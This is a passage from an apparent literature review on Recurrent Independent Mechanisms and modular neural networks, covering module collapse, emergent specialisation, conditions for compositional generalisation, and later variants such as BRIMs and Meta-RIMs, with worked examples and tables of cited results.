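The claim about RIMs is that a modular design leads modules to specialise, and that specialisation improves performance. These results support the second step but count against the first, because Mittal and colleagues' modular models did not reliably develop specialised modules when trained only on the task. The advantage of RIMs over LSTMs may therefore come largely from something other than specialisation.

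However, Mittal and colleagues tested modular models that blend the outputs of all modules with soft weights. RIMs use hard selection, which they left to future work, including whether it makes collapse worse. The rules they used were simple, mostly linear and free of noise, and they did not tune the models' settings.

Their tests under changed conditions were also mild. They used inputs with a larger variance than in training, or sequences of a different length, such as 30 elements instead of 10. The results closely tracked those under the training conditions. None of the tests used combinations of rules that had been held back from training.

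Researchers would have to adapt the scores before applying them to a RIM network. Alignment assumes one module for each rule, but a RIM network with four of six modules active runs four modules under every rule. Researchers would instead have to compare whole sets of active modules, or test what each module contributes by removing it.

### Why training tends towards collapse

In *Modular Networks* (2018), Kirsch, Kunze and Barber trained networks that choose among modules based on the data, and they drew attention to what they called module collapse. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) explains how it arises in networks where a component called a router picks the modules that process each input. As with Parascandolo and colleagues' experts, a module with a slight early lead gets more training and keeps being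 chosen, until the router rates every other module as worse.

They illustrate this with points scattered around two straight lines. A simple version with numbers shows how training gets stuck. Suppose half of the data follow y = x and the other half y = 2x. Module 1 computes y = 1.2x and module 2 computes y = 4x, and the router sends each point to the module with the smaller error. At x = 1, the squared errors are:

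| | Data from y = x | Data from y = 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 at the start (slope 1.2) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Module 2 at the start (slope 4) | 9 | 4 |
| Module 1 after training on all the data (slope 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Module 1 has the lower error on every point, so it alone gets trained, and its slope settles at 1.5, halfway between the two lines. Module 2 still has a slope of 4 and a higher error on both lines. If the router had sent the second line's points to module 2 for a while, both modules could have reached zero error. It never did, because module 1 always had the lower error at the time.

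Soft weights don't remove the problem, because when the output is Σ p_m y_m, the error signal that reaches module m's output is multiplied by p_m. If two modules have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets a signal nine times as strong as the second. A hard choice is the extreme case, where the multiplier is 1 or 0.

RIM networks are partly protected from collapse because k_A modules must update at every step. With four of six active, at most two modules can go unused. But partial collapse remains possible, because an inactive module gets no direct signal that would raise its score. In Lin's result on moving digits, the error rose sharply when all six modules ran after training with only four active, which is consistent with partial collapse.

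Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a related difficulty at the start of training. The router has to learn which modules are useful while the modules are still random, and the modules can't learn a job until the router sends them consistent inputs. In their experience, some networks never got past this stage and performed no better than chance.

A router can also divide the data too finely. Rosenbaum and colleagues imagine three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and a router that can apply up to three of them in a row. The 39 possible sequences produce 19 different slopes. If the router can choose a separate sequence for every few data points, it can fit the noise around a single line instead of the line itself. To specialise well, a network needs a router flexible enough to avoid collapse but not so flexible that it overfits in this way.

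### Attempted remedies

Rosenbaum and colleagues found that a lower learning rate for the router often stabilises early training. Other researchers had trained on easy examples before harder ones, which works only if the data have a natural order of difficulty. Neither method is a general solution.

Some remedies reward the router for its pattern of choices. The first routing networks gave the router a bonus for choosing modules it had already chosen often, which encouraged different tasks to share modules. This could lead to collapse, so later work reversed the sign of the bonus to reward variety. Kirsch and colleagues instead alternated between assigning groups of examples to modules and training the modules on them, without such a reward.

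The most dependable remedy may be to take at least part of the choice of modules away from the network. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that networks avoid both collapse and overfitting when they choose modules by task label rather than by the content of the input. *SpecDrop* (2026) goes further by assigning preferred modules to each category of data in advance and activating them with a higher probability than the others. This only works if the data come with category labels, and the network no longer discovers the categories itself, which was the point of RIMs.

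*Attention for Compositional Modularity* suggests that the fault may lie in how modules are chosen. Many of the tested methods chose modules badly for new combinations of operations unless the part of the input relevant to the choice was specified. But they did well when the researchers picked the best sequence of modules, so the modules themselves had learned useful operations.

Rossigneux and Haroun's recent method is meant to prevent collapse without labels. The network chooses the module that responds most strongly to an image. Two extra terms in the training objective reward a clear preference for a single module on each image and even use of all modules across a batch.

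In a test on photographs from 100 classes, a network using the method, with a layer divided into four modules, classified 57.8% of the images correctly, against 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and the chosen module rose from 0.036 to 0.649, where the maximum for four modules is about 1.39. With 16 modules, the method reached 56.8% accuracy, while a network with a learned router reached 51.0%, although its training also included a term for balanced use of the modules.

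They also removed each module in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on the classes that mainly used it and on all other classes:

| Network and layer | Drop on the module's own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules, second hidden layer | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
| Ordinary network, second hidden layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Competing modules, third hidden layer | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 |
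| Ordinary network, third hidden layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the third layer, the competing modules were clearly more specialised than the corresponding blocks of units in an ordinary network. In the second layer, the gap was almost the same for both networks, despite the large difference in mutual information. So even when modules match classes closely, removing one may not do much more specific damage. The method has been tried only on image classification, where the groups are kinds of object rather than processes that unfold over time.

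### Modules that form without being built in

The argument for RIMs assumes that an ordinary network won't separate independent processes by itself. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to test this. They trained a network, froze its weights and learned a mask that removed as many weights as possible without stopping the network from doing one part of the task. The remaining weights form the module for that part.

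The study tested whether networks are modular, meaning that they use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when they need the same function again. In one test, networks learned both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the networks specialised to some degree.

In another test, networks had to compute a + b and c + d, which call for the same operation on different inputs. The LSTM's accuracy shows that it had learned addition twice:

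| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |

The answers are numbers from 0 to 99, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard for ordinary networks because the same weights have to both route information and transform it. A RIM network can use attention to route information separately from transforming it. But its modules have separate weights, so if two modules need the same operation, each has to learn it.

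The researchers found the same lack of reuse on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into sequences of actions. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer to handle the full range of commands, then learned masks on a training set in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The masked networks did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, so the masks had removed weights needed only for those combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, the masks removed almost half of the weights for the jump action. The networks had apparently learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a reusable rule.

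Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that served a single class. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on that class but barely changed accuracy on the others. Ordinary networks can therefore specialise without built-in modules, but they don't necessarily divide the work in a way that suits recombination.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argued in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that many networks also separate functions in ways that researchers miss by looking at individual units. Two functions can share every unit and still occupy different directions in the space of the units' values. With two units, for example, one function could use their sum and the other their difference. Both units would then respond to both functions, but the sum could change without affecting the difference.

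Saha and colleagues look for separation between functions at three levels. At the unit level, each function has its own units. At the orthogonal level, the functions separate after a rotation of the space. At the linear level, they separate after a more general invertible transformation, which may also stretch and skew the space. For each level, Saha and colleagues learn a transformation that gives each function its own part of the space, then set one part to zero and measure how much performance drops.

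Specialisation can be tested with a double dissociation, a standard tool in neuroscience, in which damage to one part impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to another part does the reverse. One index of this subtracts the larger of the two unintended losses of accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, and sets negative results to 0. If removing A's part lowers accuracy on A by 0.8 and on B by 0.1, while removing B's part lowers accuracy on B by 0.7 and on A by 0.2, the index is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

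They applied it to recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. The figures compare a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with a task of deciding which of two stimuli is stronger:

| Nonlinearity in the network | Unit level | Orthogonal level | Linear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The networks with tanh, the activation function in a plain recurrent network, show no modularity at the level of individual units but a moderate amount after a suitable transformation. This weakens the argument based on counting zero weights, which assumed that each unit serves only one process. A monolithic network can keep two functions partly separate even when the connections between their units are not zero.

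Pretrained models showed similar patterns. In the image model Swin-Base, the style and content of a picture were almost inseparable by unit but clearly separable after a linear transformation. The same was true of grammar and meaning in language models. The tests on these models measured how well each part of the space retrieves similar images or sentences, but not whether removing a part damages one ability and spares the other.

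The researcher must specify in advance which two functions to separate, so the method can't show that a network would find the right division in unlabelled data. The two tasks in the table also come with a signal indicating which one to do, unlike balls that move through the same scene at the same time. Saha and colleagues did not test RIM networks, but their ablation test would suit these networks well, because a process may be spread across the states of several modules. Saha and colleagues leave open how separation at each level affects generalisation.

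## Compositional generalisation: new combinations of known parts

Even if a network's modules have learned separate jobs, their specialisation helps in new situations only if the network can combine those jobs in new ways. This ability is called compositional generalisation, and most experiments with RIM networks did not test it directly.

### Held-out pairs

Suppose a network watches short videos, each showing one shape making one movement, and must name both. The researcher trains it on six of the nine possible pairs:

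| | Sliding | Bouncing | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | Training | Training | Held out |
| Square | Held out | Training | Training |
| Triangle | Training | Held out | Training |

The training videos include every shape and every movement, but never a circling disc, a sliding square or a bouncing triangle. If the network also labels these combinations correctly, it generalises compositionally. A perfect score on the six training pairs doesn't show this, because the network may have learned to recognise shapes partly by their movement. For example, because no disc circles in the training videos, the network could learn that circling objects are not discs and mislabel the circling disc.

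Other changes to the videos test other abilities. The researcher could make the video of the sliding disc three times as long, add speckle to every frame, or put an unfamiliar star in the corner. A network could cope with all of these and still fail on the circling disc, since none of them involves a new pair of shape and motion. A video of a sliding star would involve a new pair, but the star itself would be new too.

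Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, give a formal definition. They consider a family of tasks that draw on a pool of M parts, with at most K parts in each task. A list z of M numbers records which parts a task contains and how strongly. A composition operator C turns z into the task itself, a function from inputs to outputs. C must meet two conditions:

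- Different lists give different tasks.
- The length of the shortest program for C grows more slowly than exponentially as K increases.

The limit on program length excludes families in which every combination has its own arbitrary meaning, because a program for such a family would need a separate entry for each combination.

A model generalises compositionally if it can learn the whole family of tasks from a limited set of training tasks. The number of training tasks must grow more slowly than exponentially with K, and any weights that minimise the error on them must also minimise the error on the whole family. The limit matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. With 16 parts there are 120 pairs, 560 triples and 8,008 sets of six, and a model that had to train on most of the sets of six would be memorising them.

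The definition is stricter than the usual experiment because it covers any setting of the weights. Researchers typically train a few networks and report their accuracy on held-out combinations. This shows whether training found a good solution, but other solutions may fit the training data equally well and fail on the new combinations.

### What the RIM tasks tested

Goyal and colleagues changed the conditions in most of their tests, but rarely by recombining familiar parts:

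| Test | Change between training and testing | New combination of known parts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A longer blank stretch | No |
| Handwritten digits | Higher resolution, so longer sequences | No |
| Simulated runner | Noise in the joints | No |
| Fetching an object | Unfamiliar distractors | No, the distractors are new parts |
| Balls behind a curtain | Part of the scene hidden | No |
| Translation | Talks instead of news and parliamentary records | Not by design |
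| Bouncing balls | More or fewer balls | Partly |

The bouncing-ball test comes closest to testing new combinations of known parts. A network trained on four balls has already been exposed to free movement and collisions, the only kinds of motion in a scene with seven balls. But the test adds more parts without changing which kinds occur together. Four balls can collide in 6 different pairs and seven balls in 21, so the network must handle more interactions of a familiar kind. The reverse test, with training on six to eight balls and testing on four, is probably easier, since a scene with four balls resembles part of a larger one.

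The balls also differed in mass and size, so Goyal and colleagues could have tested recombination directly by training the network on small light balls, large light balls and large heavy balls, and then testing it on small heavy ones. They describe no such test. Their results therefore show that RIM networks often tolerate changed conditions better than an LSTM does, but provide little evidence about whether the networks recombine what they have learned.

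### The argument in four premises

Goyal and colleagues nevertheless expected recombination. They wrote that models with sparse interactions "may better capture the compositional generative (or causal) structure of the world". *Compositional Attention* (2021), which Bengio also co-wrote, puts the idea more confidently. It describes modular systems with a bottleneck as dividing up computations and recombining them to suit the context, and links this to faster adaptation and systematic generalisation. The full argument needs four premises:

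1. The world consists of mechanisms that interact sparsely.
2. Training a modular network end to end aligns its modules with those mechanisms.
3. Aligned modules recombine correctly in new contexts.
4. Monolithic networks lack this ability.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, a modular network will generalise compositionally. Premise 4 is needed to show that the modular design is responsible for this.

### Sparse interaction

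The parts of many systems do not interact sparsely. If springs join several balls, every ball affects the others at every moment, and a model whose modules exchange information only occasionally will miss most of what happens. A part's effect can also depend on what it is combined with. Redness looks much the same on an apple as on a cheese, but melting may change the two in very different ways.

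However, the argument needs sparse interaction only in systems where someone wants to use a modular network, and some interaction does no harm if it stays in one place. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to compute four separate functions of four inputs, using a penalty that favours modular solutions. When the network had to mix two of the inputs before applying the functions, only its first layer joined them, and all later layers kept four separate channels. When it had to mix two of the outputs, only its last layer did so. But this was a single mixing step that involved two of four channels, whereas balls on springs would need mixing at every time step.

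Qian and colleagues also point to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which guarantees that any continuous function of several variables breaks down into functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q χ_q[Σ_p ψ_pq(x_p)]

Here p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1, so a function of two variables needs five outer functions χ and ten inner functions ψ. The theorem gives no reason to expect these pieces to match physical processes or to stay the same when conditions change. The argument for RIMs needs both properties, so the theorem does not show that every system is modular in the sense RIMs require.

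### Aligning modules through training

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained networks on data with known rules and found that the networks did not reliably use a separate module for each rule. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, similarly concludes that a network's design can guarantee that it composes its modules, but not that the modules specialise.

One reason is that a task usually has far more mixed solutions than separate ones. A network that must pass on two numbers can keep them in separate units, or it can store their sum and difference and recover the numbers at the output. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favour the separate version.

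Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, worked out what a network would gain from the right division. In their theory, the input x has m dimensions, and the target is a sum of k functions, each of which depends on only b directions in the input:

y(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j y_j(U_jᵀx)

The matrix U_j reduces the m numbers in x to b. A monolithic network has to learn a function of all m dimensions, and the number of training examples it needs grows exponentially with m. A modular network of the same form as the target learns functions of b dimensions, so the number of examples it needs does not depend on m. As a rough illustration, a grid with ten points along each dimension takes a million examples in six dimensions but only 100 in two.

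This result treats networks as linear functions of their weights and assumes that module outputs are summed and that each module receives a narrow input. RIM modules may not meet the last condition. When the input is a single vector, they can all end up reading that vector at different strengths, and the theory then gives no reason to expect a saving. When the input has many rows, such as positions in an image, attention can narrow what each module reads.

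Boopathy and colleagues then trained networks on a target made of sine waves, each varying along a random direction in the input. Starting from random weights, the ordinary modular network needed more training examples than the monolithic one to reach the same error, although its structure suited the task. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising modular networks. On a nonlinear variant of the task, the modular network did better, with a test loss of 0.56 compared with 1.30 for the monolithic one.

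They also developed a learning rule that helps a modular network find the right division. Before ordinary training, the rule searches for directions that let the network fit the training data with small weights, because they expected the wrong directions to require large weights. Ordinary training then starts from the directions it found. With this rule, the modular network did better than the other two on the sine waves, and its loss on the nonlinear variant dropped to 0.39. The directions the rule found lined up with the true ones.

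Their test on photographs comes closer to compositional generalisation. Each input joined several images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the network had to name the class of every image. With the learning rule, it also learned to classify combinations of classes that were absent from training. But contrary to the theory, the amount of data it needed still rose with the size of the task. Boopathy and colleagues again attribute this to optimisation.

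Qian and colleagues trained networks that developed modules without having them built in. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units and learned four functions, each of a different input. During training, every unit received random noise with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. With α = 0, the noise was equally strong in every unit, and the networks mixed the four inputs. With α = 1, which resembles the variability of some real neurons, or α = 2, the units separated into four groups, one for each function.

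The extra error from the noise explains why. For a network with one hidden layer, it is

ΔL = σ² Σ w²|h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over every outgoing weight w of every hidden unit. With α = 0, only the size of the weights matters, and mixing the inputs costs nothing extra. With a higher α, active units cost more, which favours units that respond only to the input they need. In linear networks, α = 2 noise did not produce modules, so the nonlinear units matter too. Adding a similar term to the training objective produced modules without any noise.

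But the data needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of inputs D. To learn that the first output does not depend on the other inputs, the network needs examples close enough together to show what happens when each input changes. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed is proportional to D × m^D, where m is the number of points needed for a single input. With m = 10, this is 200 for two inputs and 40,000 for four. A learner given the input that each output depends on might need only about ten.

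Competition between modules might serve the same purpose as the penalty in RIMs, as it did for the competing experts of Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, which started out roughly equal. In RIM networks, however, the evidence of specialisation is only suggestive, and nobody has shown that competition finds the right division with less data. Premise 2 is therefore the weakest part of the argument for RIMs, although the studies by Boopathy and Qian show that extra training pressure can align modules with a task.

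### Conditions for recombining modules

Even when modules fit their training tasks perfectly, they may not work together in a new combination. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, studied when they must. In their setting, a network called the teacher generates tasks, and a student network learns from the teacher's examples. Both are hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. The teacher has M modules, each a matrix of weights Θ^(m), and it combines at most K of them in each task:

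W = Σ_m z^(m) Θ^(m)

The list z sets how strongly each module contributes. A small task network then uses the weights W to turn inputs into outputs. The student receives only the inputs and outputs, so it must infer its own list for each task.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student with no training error also solves every other combination of modules under three main conditions:

- **Compositional support.** Every module appears in at least one training task.
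- **Connected support.** No group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. A chain of training combinations, each sharing a module with the next, must link all of them.
- **No excess capacity.** The student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. With more modules than training tasks, it could give each task its own module and learn nothing about what the tasks share.

The proof also relies on technical assumptions, such as the inputs covering the whole input space. When the proof applies, the student's modules match the teacher's up to a linear transformation.

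For example, suppose the teacher has six modules and uses two per task. A student's training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 covers every module, but the student may still fail on the pair 1–6, because no training task combines one of modules 1 to 3 with one of modules 4 to 6. Adding the pair 3–4 links all six modules in a chain, and the student can then solve all 15 pairs after training on only five. Three tasks from each of these five pairs, with different strengths, are almost certain to be enough. With 32 modules, a chain takes 31 of the 496 pairs.

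The gap in the chain matters because hidden units have no fixed order. Take a task network with two hidden units and the output max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), and suppose that the student has learned module A with its two units swapped:

| | Teacher's (w₁, w₂) | Student's (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Module B | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| A and B together | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

The swap makes no difference when A works alone, because the output adds the two units. The student therefore fits both modules perfectly. But when A and B are combined at x = 1, the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 0. A training task that combined both modules would have exposed the error.

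The experiments agreed with the theory. Hypernetwork students did well on held-out combinations when training tasks combined two or more modules, and poorly when each task used only one, which leaves every module isolated. Two monolithic methods, ANIL and MAML, failed on the held-out combinations. ANIL learns one set of features for all tasks and a separate output layer for each, while MAML learns starting weights and adapts them to each task. The hypernetworks did worse than both methods when one module was missing from training.

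Schug and colleagues found the same advantage in two grid worlds whose tasks were not designed around the student's form of composition. In one, an agent's preferences for coloured objects combined up to three of eight hidden preference modules. In the other, a goal specified a maze, an object, an action and a quarter of the grid. In both, the hypernetworks predicted values or actions for new combinations more accurately than the monolithic methods.

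The proof also has limits that bear on RIM networks:

- It assumes unlimited data and does not show that training will reach the solution. In the experiments, the data needed seemed to grow unfavourably with the number of modules.
- Some extra capacity helped training. But when tasks switched modules simply on or off, students with more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or twice its modules recovered the modules noticeably less well.
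- Accuracy fell when a test task combined more modules than any training task. Going from four balls to seven is a change of this kind.

RIM networks also combine modules differently, by exchanging messages and passing all states to a shared decoder. But a similar mismatch could arise, because an active module learns to use messages from the modules that were useful to it in training, and may not be able to use messages from others. The shared decoder poses the same risk.

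An experiment by Qian and colleagues shows that a well-structured network can still fail to generalise. The network processed two inputs in separate channels, then combined the channels' outputs. It learned the bell-shaped function exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)) from points where both inputs had the same sign, and was tested on points where the signs differed. On most runs, but not all, its test error nearly matched its training error, while a fully connected network did much worse on the test points.

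But 2 or 3 of every 20 modular networks found another solution. In a simplified form, each channel outputs x² with the sign of x, and the final stage ignores the sign of the total. At the training point (0.6, 0.6), the channels give 0.36 and 0.36, and the network correctly outputs exp(−1.44), or 0.24. At (0.6, −0.6), the channels give 0.36 and −0.36, which cancel, so the network outputs 1 when the right answer is still 0.24. The training data can't rule this solution out because positive values of one input never occur with negative values of the other. The two groups are disconnected in much the same way as the modules in Schug's example. Most networks still found the right function, so training may succeed even when the conditions that guarantee it aren't met.

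Later work on language models also distinguishes finding modules from combining them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for training on worked examples to recover the separate skills behind them, along with the rules for selecting and reusing intermediate results. It also examines when these skills and rules can be combined to solve new problems. A recovered module can work wherever its local prerequisites hold, while a template that mixes several steps stays tied to the context in which the model learned it.

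### Ordinary networks that compose

Several of these results support premise 4, that monolithic networks can't recombine what they have learned. ANIL and MAML failed on held-out combinations, Qian's fully connected networks failed on unseen signs, and *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* concludes that systematic generalisation requires a modular architecture. But Redhardt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the hypernetwork study, found that plain networks can generalise systematically too.

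The tasks came from a similar family, in which a teacher adds up to K of M weight matrices. The learner was a multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network without modules, which received the input together with a description of the task. Between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks were held out, and the networks were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Performance on held-out tasks improved with more tasks and larger networks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

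The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 matrices and up to three per task, R² on held-out combinations was 1.00 when the network received the list z directly, a rotated version of it, or a sentence naming the parts. It was between 0.95 and 0.98 when the network received a nonlinearly scrambled version of the list or only examples of the task.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a plain network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with M, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. The larger the family, the fewer neurons the general solution needs relative to memorisation. They could not prove that training finds this solution, although earlier work suggests that training tends to favour simple solutions.

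The plain networks still did badly when a part was missing from training, or when some parts never appeared together with the rest. Redhardt and colleagues proved that no learner, modular or not, can be guaranteed to generalise from disconnected training tasks, because teachers that behave differently on new combinations can produce identical training data. The score also fell noticeably when a few parts were rare, but not when a few were very common.

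Ordinary vision networks may need to train on a large share of the possible combinations to generalise to the rest. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on grids like the shape-and-movement grid above, where each of two concepts has n values and each value appears in k training combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, as in that grid, the classifiers were nearly perfect on the pairs they had seen, but on coloured digits their accuracy at naming the digit dropped by around 78% on unseen pairs.

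With only one combination per value, training on four times as many images still left drops of 60–80%. Adding values or combinations helped, even when the total number of images stayed the same. Uselis and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the diversity of the data, not the amount. Redhardt's results are consistent with this, because the networks improved as they were trained on more distinct tasks.

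Uselis and colleagues also examined how the classifiers represented the images. A representation is linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each part. The vector for an unseen pair then follows from three known ones:

circling disc = sliding disc + circling triangle − sliding triangle

All three pairs on the right are in the training set of the grid. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with such a representation and suitably independent vectors, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to classify all the others correctly. The calculation needs known pairs that link the parts, which is similar to the requirement of connected support.

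But the classifiers developed this structure only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations. Above that threshold, accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets. Large pretrained image models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, had part of this structure. With two combinations per value, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on some concepts in every dataset but did much worse on others. Larger training sets don't automatically include the missing combinations. Most of the noun-adjective pairs that Uselis and colleagues checked never occurred together in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images.

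Redhardt's study also found that the better a linear decoder could read the parts of a task from a network's hidden units, the better the network did on held-out tasks. In networks that failed, the deeper layers lost this information, even when the input stated the parts directly. The same relation held for four image generators that had to combine familiar things, such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. How easily the parts could be decoded accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success across different kinds of prompt.

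Ordinary networks may also contain modules that nobody designed. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) pruned weights to investigate whether networks split tasks into subroutines or match inputs to stored templates. Redhardt and colleagues cite their work as evidence that monolithic networks can discover modular subnetworks. By contrast, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber found that networks seemed to learn particular combinations on the SCAN commands. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) lists SCAN among the standard language tests, together with CFQ, which turns questions into database queries, and COGS, which turns sentences into logical forms. It also notes that later results cast doubt on the early failures by showing that similar models can generalise compositionally.

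Premise 4 is therefore too strong, but modular networks may still need fewer combinations than monolithic ones. Redhardt and colleagues agree that architecture affects how much data a model needs, but their example is the transformer, which scaled better than the multilayer perceptron and has no separate modules like those in RIMs. Qian's experiment with a bell-shaped function supports this weaker claim more directly. The modular networks usually found the right function when the training data covered half of the input region, while the others came close only when it covered nearly all of it.

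In that experiment, however, the researchers had built the right division into the network. RIM networks have to learn the division during training, which may take as much data as modularity saves. Testing this would mean training RIM networks and LSTMs on the same family of combinations, varying the share held out, and comparing how many training combinations each model needs. Goyal and colleagues did not run this comparison.

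## Later recurrent and state-space models with selective modules

Each module in a RIM network has its own state and weights, updates only when it ranks high enough, and exchanges information with the other modules through attention. Later models kept some of these design choices and dropped others, so their results help show which ones matter.

### Layers of modules with feedback

Mittal and colleagues stacked RIM networks in layers and called the result bidirectional RIMs, or BRIMs. In an ordinary stack of recurrent networks, each layer reads only from the layer below. A BRIMs module can also read from the layer above. It reads the layer below at the current step and the layer above at the previous step, because the layer above has not yet run. Attention determines how much the module takes from the layer below, the layer above and a null input.

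Suppose each layer is a single row, and a module scores the null input 0, the layer below 1 and the layer above 2. Its weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If noise in the input lowers the score for the layer below to −1, the weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, and the module relies almost entirely on the layer above.

Mittal and colleagues trained a two-layer modular network to classify CIFAR-10 images one pixel at a time. On average, the modules gave the layer above only 2.86% of their attention, but on 95.1% of the images they gave it at least 50% of their attention at least five times. When the researchers replaced some pixels with random values, the share of attention on the layer above increased.

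To separate the effects of layers, feedback and modules, they trained networks on small images (14×14 for digits and 16×16 for photographs) and tested them on larger ones. The table gives accuracies averaged over three trials.

| Model | Digits, 19×19 | Digits, 24×24 | Photographs, 24×24 | Photographs, 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 42.3% | 25.2% | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| LSTM, two layers with attention and feedback | 40.1% | 20.8% | 54.6% | 43.0% |
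| RIM network, one layer | 67.1% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 40.1% |
| RIM network, two layers, no feedback | 72.0% | 50.3% | 54.6% | 46.8% |
| BRIMs | 74.2% | 51.4% | 57.7% | 52.2% |

On digits at 24×24, adding a second layer to a RIM network raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and adding feedback raised it by another 1.1. On photographs at 32×32, the two gains were 6.7 and 5.4 points. The extra layer therefore mattered at least as much as the feedback. On photographs, the LSTM with layers, attention and feedback beat the one-layer RIM network, so accuracy could also be improved without modules. BRIMs' lead over RIMs on digits at 19×19 is uncertain. The original RIM paper reported 73.4% for RIMs on that test, and using that figure would reduce the lead from 7.1 points to 0.8.

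In an adding task, the networks learned to add two marked numbers in a stream of 1,000 and were then tested on streams of 2,000. With two numbers to add, BRIMs made no measurable error, while the LSTM had an error of 0.084. With five, BRIMs had an error of 1.23 and the LSTM 2.74. With ten, BRIMs had an error of 11.90, worse than the 9.16 of a baseline that guessed at random but knew how many numbers there were. BRIMs could therefore handle longer streams than those in training, but not much larger sums.

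On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, BRIMs reached a perplexity of 36.8, against 38.1 for the two-layer RIM network without feedback and 41.8 for an LSTM. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Mittal and colleagues note that the Relational Memory Core has better published results than theirs. On ten Atari games, BRIMs outscored one-layer RIMs on seven and the LSTM on all ten, though the scores on Bank Heist were 1,155 for BRIMs and 1,153 for the LSTM.

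### Fast modules and slow attention

BRIMs changed the architecture, whereas Madan and colleagues changed how a RIM network learns. Their method, Meta-RIMs, separates the weights of the modules from those of the two attention steps. They hypothesised that an agent's pieces of knowledge stay useful across tasks, but that the agent may need to adjust a few of them quickly, while the rules for choosing and connecting them should change slowly.

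Training alternates between two loops:

1. In the fast loop, the agent trains on short stretches of experience. Only the weights of the active modules change, along with the part of the network that chooses actions.
2. In the slow loop, the agent trains on stretches four times as long. Only the attention weights change, along with the part that estimates future reward.

This is a light form of meta-learning. In many meta-learning methods, the slow loop accounts for how its changes would affect learning in the fast loop. Madan and colleagues did not backpropagate through the fast loop's updates, so their method amounts to alternately training two sets of weights on different time spans.

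They tested agents with five modules, three of them active, on nine tasks from the MiniGrid and BabyAI grid worlds. The Meta-RIMs agents needed less experience to learn than ordinary RIM and LSTM agents did, and the gap was wider on the harder tasks. The researchers then took agents trained on the easiest version of a task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and tested them in larger rooms without further training:

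| Agent | Success, harder level | Success, hardest level | Reward, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-RIMs | 100% | 47% | 0.45 |
| LSTM | 100% | 19% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary RIM network | 89% | 2% | 0.01 |

The ordinary RIM agent did worse than the LSTM at both levels, so the modular design gave no advantage by itself in this test. The improvement came from the training schedule, or from the schedule and the modules together. In a separate experiment, an LSTM trained at two speeds also learned better than an ordinary LSTM, but the transfer test did not include a two-speed LSTM. The results also include no measure of spread.

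When Madan and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the attention weights learned fast and the modules slowly, reward and success rate were much lower. Training everything together with a lower learning rate for the attention weights also slowed learning. The benefit therefore depends on having two separate loops and on which weights go in each. Updating only the active modules in the fast loop worked better than updating all of them.

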